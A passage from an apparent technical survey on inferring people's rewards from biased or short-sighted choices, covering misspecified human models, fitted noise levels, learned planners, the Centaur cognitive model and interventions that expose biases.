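Guessing among four candidates gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing. For the driver who planned three steps ahead, the loss is 0.696 lower than guessing, which is very close to ln 2, the reduction from a yes-or-no answer that divides the four candidates into two pairs. For the driver who planned five steps ahead, the loss is 0.562 lower, which matches an answer that separates one candidate from the other three. The short-sighted drivers thus revealed one fact about their taste for speed.

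The reward estimated from the driver with the longest horizon was far from the true one, but planning with it still gave a return of 0.856. If all four reward functions lead to much the same behaviour, choosing the wrong one does little harm on that road, but it could do much more harm in a situation where they lead to different behaviour.

In small random decision problems, every bias except loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at one or more tested strengths. However, the main statistical comparison used the best strength of each bias, which favours the biased planners. At extreme strengths, many of the biases made inference worse.

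Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfect planner never takes the near prize when the far one is worth more. At β = 0.1, a noisy player facing a far prize of 10 takes the near prize in 33% of rounds if it is worth 3 and in 38% if it is worth 5. An observer who knows β and watches enough rounds can tell the two values apart. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but did not test this on people.

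### The cost of a wrong assumption

These benefits disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated every simulated person as noisy-rational with β = 10, it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs.

The corridor game shows that observing someone can be worse than not observing her. The observer again considers it equally likely that the far prize is worth 10 or 1 to the player. It is worth 10, but she looks only three steps ahead and takes the prize worth 3. The observer's log loss starts at 0.69 and stays there if he knows her horizon. If he instead assumes noisy-rational choice with β = 1, it rises to 6.9 after this round and to 13.7 after a second identical one.

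Log loss grows without limit as confidence in a wrong belief approaches certainty, but an AI agent that acted on that belief would lose at most 7 points a round. The comparison with the initial beliefs therefore measures how misleading the evidence became, not how much an agent would lose by using it.

A roughly correct model often avoided the problem. In many cases, assuming the right bias at the wrong strength gave better results than assuming noise, and so did confusing the two main forms of myopia by treating a short horizon as steep discounting or the reverse. Peysakhovich's results were more mixed, since one of his two models of self-control ranked the snacks wrongly when he fitted it to data from the other.

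Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the human model harms reward inference. They measured the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the person's choices, where p is the true probability of a choice and q is the probability the model gives it. If a player always takes the 3 and the model gives that choice a probability of one third, the divergence is ln 3, or 1.1. With β = 1, the divergence is 7.0.

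Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of observed choices, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a true reward far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She matches the model unless her reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case her chance of picking a number from one very narrow interval is about a billion times higher than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, her behavior still differs very little from the model's predictions. But if the only recorded choice falls inside the interval, it is strong evidence of a parameter below 0.001, and an observer who relies on the model misses this. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person's departure from the model has to coincide with the choices in the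 data.

A second theorem rules out such cases by adding a condition:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · divergence

Improving the human model lowers the limit on the reward error when the log probability of every action is a concave function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose it more often, raising it further must not make them switch back to vanilla.

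A short planning horizon breaks the condition. If a player cannot see the far prize, her choices don't depend on its value, so the curvature is zero and the theorem offers no protection. Hong and colleagues apply it to the other form of myopia, a discount factor that is too low, and show that the divergence is at most

2 · A · R · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. This limit is very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.7, it is 53. By comparison, someone who always takes an action to which the model gives a one-in-a-million chance has a divergence of only 14. The result supports the idea that better models lead to better inferences, but it doesn't tell anyone how good a model needs to be.

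Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on people. Ten demonstrators played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. The pad's position served as the unknown reward. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled demonstrations and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the pad's position using a series of assumed models, from a near-optimal player to an exact copy of the human policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

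This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the unknown reward was a single number and every assumed model was a mixture of near-optimal play and the human policy. A real attempt to model people could be wrong in some other way, for example by correcting for a fear of crashing that players don't have. The theorems also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, so they don't cover the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found in the gym example.

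### Fitting a noise level

An observer who can't identify the bias may still be able to measure how unreliable a person is. To measure this, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave a person a reward function, recorded the resulting choices, and found the β that made those choices most probable. They then used this β to infer the person's reward in other tasks and compared the results with those from the usual default of β = 1.

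Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around a grid with tiles of four colours, and an observer had to infer how much each colour was worth. They gave the simulated people three biases: a low discount factor, attention to the best moment only, and optimism or pessimism. They measured normalised regret, which is 0 for an agent that plans with the true reward and 1 for one that does no better than moving at random.

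Fitting β reduced regret for the short-sighted people and for those who attended only to the best moment. For people with both biases, the average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The last two figures have standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10, so the difference between them could be due to chance. In other cases the perfect model did much better than the fitted β, and for optimism the fitted β was no better than the default.

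A measured β is useful only if it also holds in the next task. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β hardly changed from one reward function to another. For optimists it changed much more, so a value from the calibration task could be wrong in another task. But a stable β was not enough to identify the reward function. When the discount factor was as low as 0.1, β was stable and the noisy-rational model fitted the behaviour closely, but many reward functions fitted it about equally well.

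Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β. But if she makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so an observer who assumes a high β soon rules that function out. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

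Underestimating a person's reliability can still do harm when the observer chooses which questions to ask. One simulated person was reliable when comparing two routes (β = 10) but poor at demonstrating one (β = 0.1). An observer who assumed β = 1 for both underrated her comparisons and asked for feedback that was less useful. Even with the same β for both kinds of feedback, comparisons were more informative when β was low and demonstrations when it was high. A demonstrator can make many mistakes that reveal little about her preferences, whereas a well-chosen comparison gives her only two options, both relevant to the question.

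In a small study, seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. For each function, the researchers fitted β to the participant's choices under the other four. This improved the inferences from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was greatest when the observer could choose between the two kinds of feedback. However, the researchers had made demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls, which cause errors that are close to random. The study therefore shows that it is worth measuring how noisy people's choices are, but not that a noise level can represent short-sightedness.

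### Why a noise level cannot reverse a bias

In the corridor game, suppose an observer fits β to a player whose errors are systematic. The player looks three steps ahead and plays four calibration boards, each with 3 points nearby and 10 points farther away. On three boards the 10 points are within her horizon, and she walks to them. On the fourth they are four steps away, and she takes the 3. She makes the best choice 75% of the time, so the fitted β is ln 3 / 7, or about 0.16.

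The observer now watches her choose between a snack worth 3 and a tool four steps away, which the observer thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1 to her. She takes the snack because she doesn't see the tool. With the fitted β, the probability that the tool is worth 10 falls from 50% to 30%, whereas with β = 1 it would fall to 0.1%. But a lower β only slows the mistake of treating her choice as evidence about the tool. After ten identical rounds, the probability with the fitted β is about 1 in 4,400, even though she never saw the tool.

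Fitting β has a further limit when the scale of the reward is unknown, because in one-off choices halving β then only doubles the inferred rewards and leaves their order unchanged. Fitting β could help in Ghosal and colleagues' grid partly because they had fixed the overall size of the rewards. It is most useful when there are few observations, people's reliability varies between tasks, or the observer has to combine several kinds of feedback.

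### A different coefficient for each answer

A coefficient that varies from answer to answer can change the order of the rewards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge of whether a rater's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. If D is the judge's estimate of that probability, they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

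where t is the threshold at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

Suppose three raters prefer a biased answer and one prefers the correct one. If every rater has the same β, the Bradley-Terry model always scores the biased answer higher, by ln 3 divided by β. If β varies between raters, the correct answer scores higher whenever its supporter's β is more than three times that of each other rater. The correction comes from the judge's opinion about which answer is biased, rather than from a better estimate of how noisy people are.

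Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke particular biases, such as the Linda problem, in which many people think a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, trained a reward model on these preferences, and used it to fine-tune a language model. On the larger of their two data sets, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before fine-tuning, about 1.7% after fine-tuning with a fixed β, and 67.6% with the varying β. Assigning β at random did not help.

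The improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. For all 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the proportion of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one percentage point. The judge also needed help from Horter and colleagues, who gave it 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for biases on which it was systematically wrong.

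No human raters took part, and every question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. When a choice looks short-sighted, there is often no such answer. If a rater prefers a plan that pays off sooner, a judge who sees only the two plans can't tell whether the rater overlooked the later consequences or wants the money now. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They argue that the method intervenes only where psychologists have long documented errors. Present bias is also well documented, but economists still disagree about when it is an error.

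### Learning the planner itself

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network performs ten rounds of an approximate Bellman update, and training can alter the details of the update to match how a person plans. To infer a person's reward function, the researchers hold the network's settings fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the person's.

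They developed two algorithms, which differ in how they prevent the network from explaining the behaviour with an absurd combination of planner and reward:

- Known rewards: The network first learns the planner from tasks whose rewards the researchers know. They then freeze the planner and use it to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks.
- Near-optimal start: The network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner. The researchers use it to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards, then adjust the planner and the rewards together. This assumes that people are reasonably good at what they do.

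The tests used 12 simulated people on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which held rewards. Six people represented perfect planning, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short horizon, overconfidence and underconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of the same planners. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also trained the network to imitate a noisy-rational or a perfect planner and kept it fixed. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward:

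| Simulated person | Learned from known rewards | Learned from near-optimal start | Assumed noisy-rational | Assumed perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 89.5% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 67.0% |
| Perfect planner | 86.9% | 88.5% | 73.9% | 87.3% |
| Short horizon | 81.0% | 82.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| Short horizon, noisy | 95.6% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 77.7% |
| Naive hyperbolic, noisy | 98.5% | 75.8% | 77.3% | 52.8% |

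On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either standard model, but the advantage was much smaller for short-sighted people. When the short-sighted person's choices contained no noise, assuming a perfect planner worked about as well as learning the person's actual planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that results like this occur because an agent can do well on these grids if it knows where the best reward is, and a person who eventually gets there reveals the location even if she plans badly.

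The network also introduced errors. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner and inferred the reward of a perfect simulated person, the agent obtained 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact planner also reached 87.5% for the short-sighted person without noise, more than either learning algorithm, even though using it meant wrongly assuming that she planned perfectly. But it averaged only 48% for the six noisy people, because it made almost no allowance for random mistakes.

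Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming noisy rationality, and that approximate planning lost about 11 points where they measured its effect directly. The two effects are similar in size, although they conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle to using the method on people. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, and the algorithm that relied on known rewards needed those rewards for 7,000 of them. Each demonstration was a complete policy, giving the probability of every action in every square. At least half the squares on each grid were open, so the 8,000 policies covered at least 780,000 decisions. A participant who walks across a grid once reveals one choice in each of perhaps twenty squares. Shah and colleagues call the lack of human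 data a core limitation.

### Ten million human choices

Psychologists now have much larger collections of behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present what they call a foundation model of human cognition, built by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B (heise online, *Study*). The journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports that the training data, Psych-101, contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. The journal version also reports success with new cover stories, altered task structures and entirely new kinds of task.

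Psych-101 is larger than Shah and colleagues' data set, but it covers many different tasks. It averages about 63,000 choices per experiment, less than a tenth as many as Shah and colleagues used for one kind of grid. Whether it can make up for this depends on how similarly people plan in different tasks. Centaur's success with new tasks suggests that the tasks have something in common, but this might be habits of choice rather than a way of pursuing rewards.

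A more basic difficulty is that Centaur, like the plain imitation model in the traffic games, is a policy. It predicts choices from a description of the task and what has happened so far, but a planner must also predict how those choices would change if the person wanted something else.

Shah and colleagues' results show that how well a model predicts behaviour can be a poor guide to how well it infers rewards. When they left out the near-optimal start and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the network predicted actions on new layouts better than either of their proposed algorithms. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect simulated person's actions, but an agent using the inferred reward obtained only 2.6% of the maximum, because what the network had learned about the behaviour was stored in the planner rather than the reward. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of actions,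 partly because several moves were often equally good, yet an agent using its inferred reward obtained 98.1% of the maximum.

A researcher could still try to use Centaur as a planner by describing a task with several possible payoffs, having Centaur predict choices under each, and seeing which payoffs best explain what a person did. This would resemble learning the planner from known rewards, with Psych-101 as the source of known-reward tasks. It would work only for experiments in which participants cared about the stated payoffs. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* lists risk-taking, reward learning and moral dilemmas among the subjects that Psych-101 covers, but a moral dilemma usually has no payoff that determines what a participant wants.

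Critics dispute whether Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing a mechanism, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs does not show that a system produces them the way people do.

Reward inference could use any model that responds to changes in payoffs as people do, even if its mechanism is not human-like. But the criticism matters outside the conditions the data cover, which is where an AI agent would need the inferred reward. If a model has learned which choices usually go together without learning why, its good predictions in known experiments are weak grounds for trusting it when both the task and the person's goal are new.

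### What an observer can learn by intervening

More observation may not help even when the list of possible biases is short. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with a fixed probability. She learns these probabilities from experience, but a bias distorts what she perceives. Before each choice, she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest rate. An observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

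In the simplest case, a biased user perceives a success correctly with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, u is 1 and v is 0.5. She then perceives success 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). If she starts with the same beliefs as an unbiased user whose option actually succeeds 70% of the time, they will behave identically. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the two users' choices can tell them apart, however long the record. In simulations, statistical classifiers were right 50% of the time.

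An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the two users apart. Experimenters who set the payoffs themselves know these outcomes, but a company that records only its customers' clicks does not.

Confirmation bias gives the observer more evidence to use. A user with this bias is more likely to mistake a failure for a success when she already thinks highly of the option. She may never abandon an inferior option because she misreads the evidence against it. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one by round 1,000. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal this bias.

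An intervention can provably distinguish biased users from unbiased ones. The observer forces an option the user trusts to fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence and switches, while a biased one stays. If the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of forced failures can reduce the chance of misclassifying her to any chosen level. In a simulation, 16 forced failures were enough to classify users correctly about 95% of the time, far fewer than the 260 that the proof guarantees will suffice. In a gentler version, the user chose freely and the observer intervened only when she picked the trusted option. This took 27 rounds but exposed unbiased users to an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1.

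The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. If a user overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure, she reacts to forced failures just as her unbiased counterpart does. The observer must therefore know enough about the suspected bias to design an intervention that affects the two candidate users differently.

Biechy and colleagues did not test their method on people, and their theorems do not cover myopia. They consider 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend limiting tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can verify the evidence. For a short planning horizon, a suitable intervention can be as mild as openly moving the far prize in the corridor one step closer.
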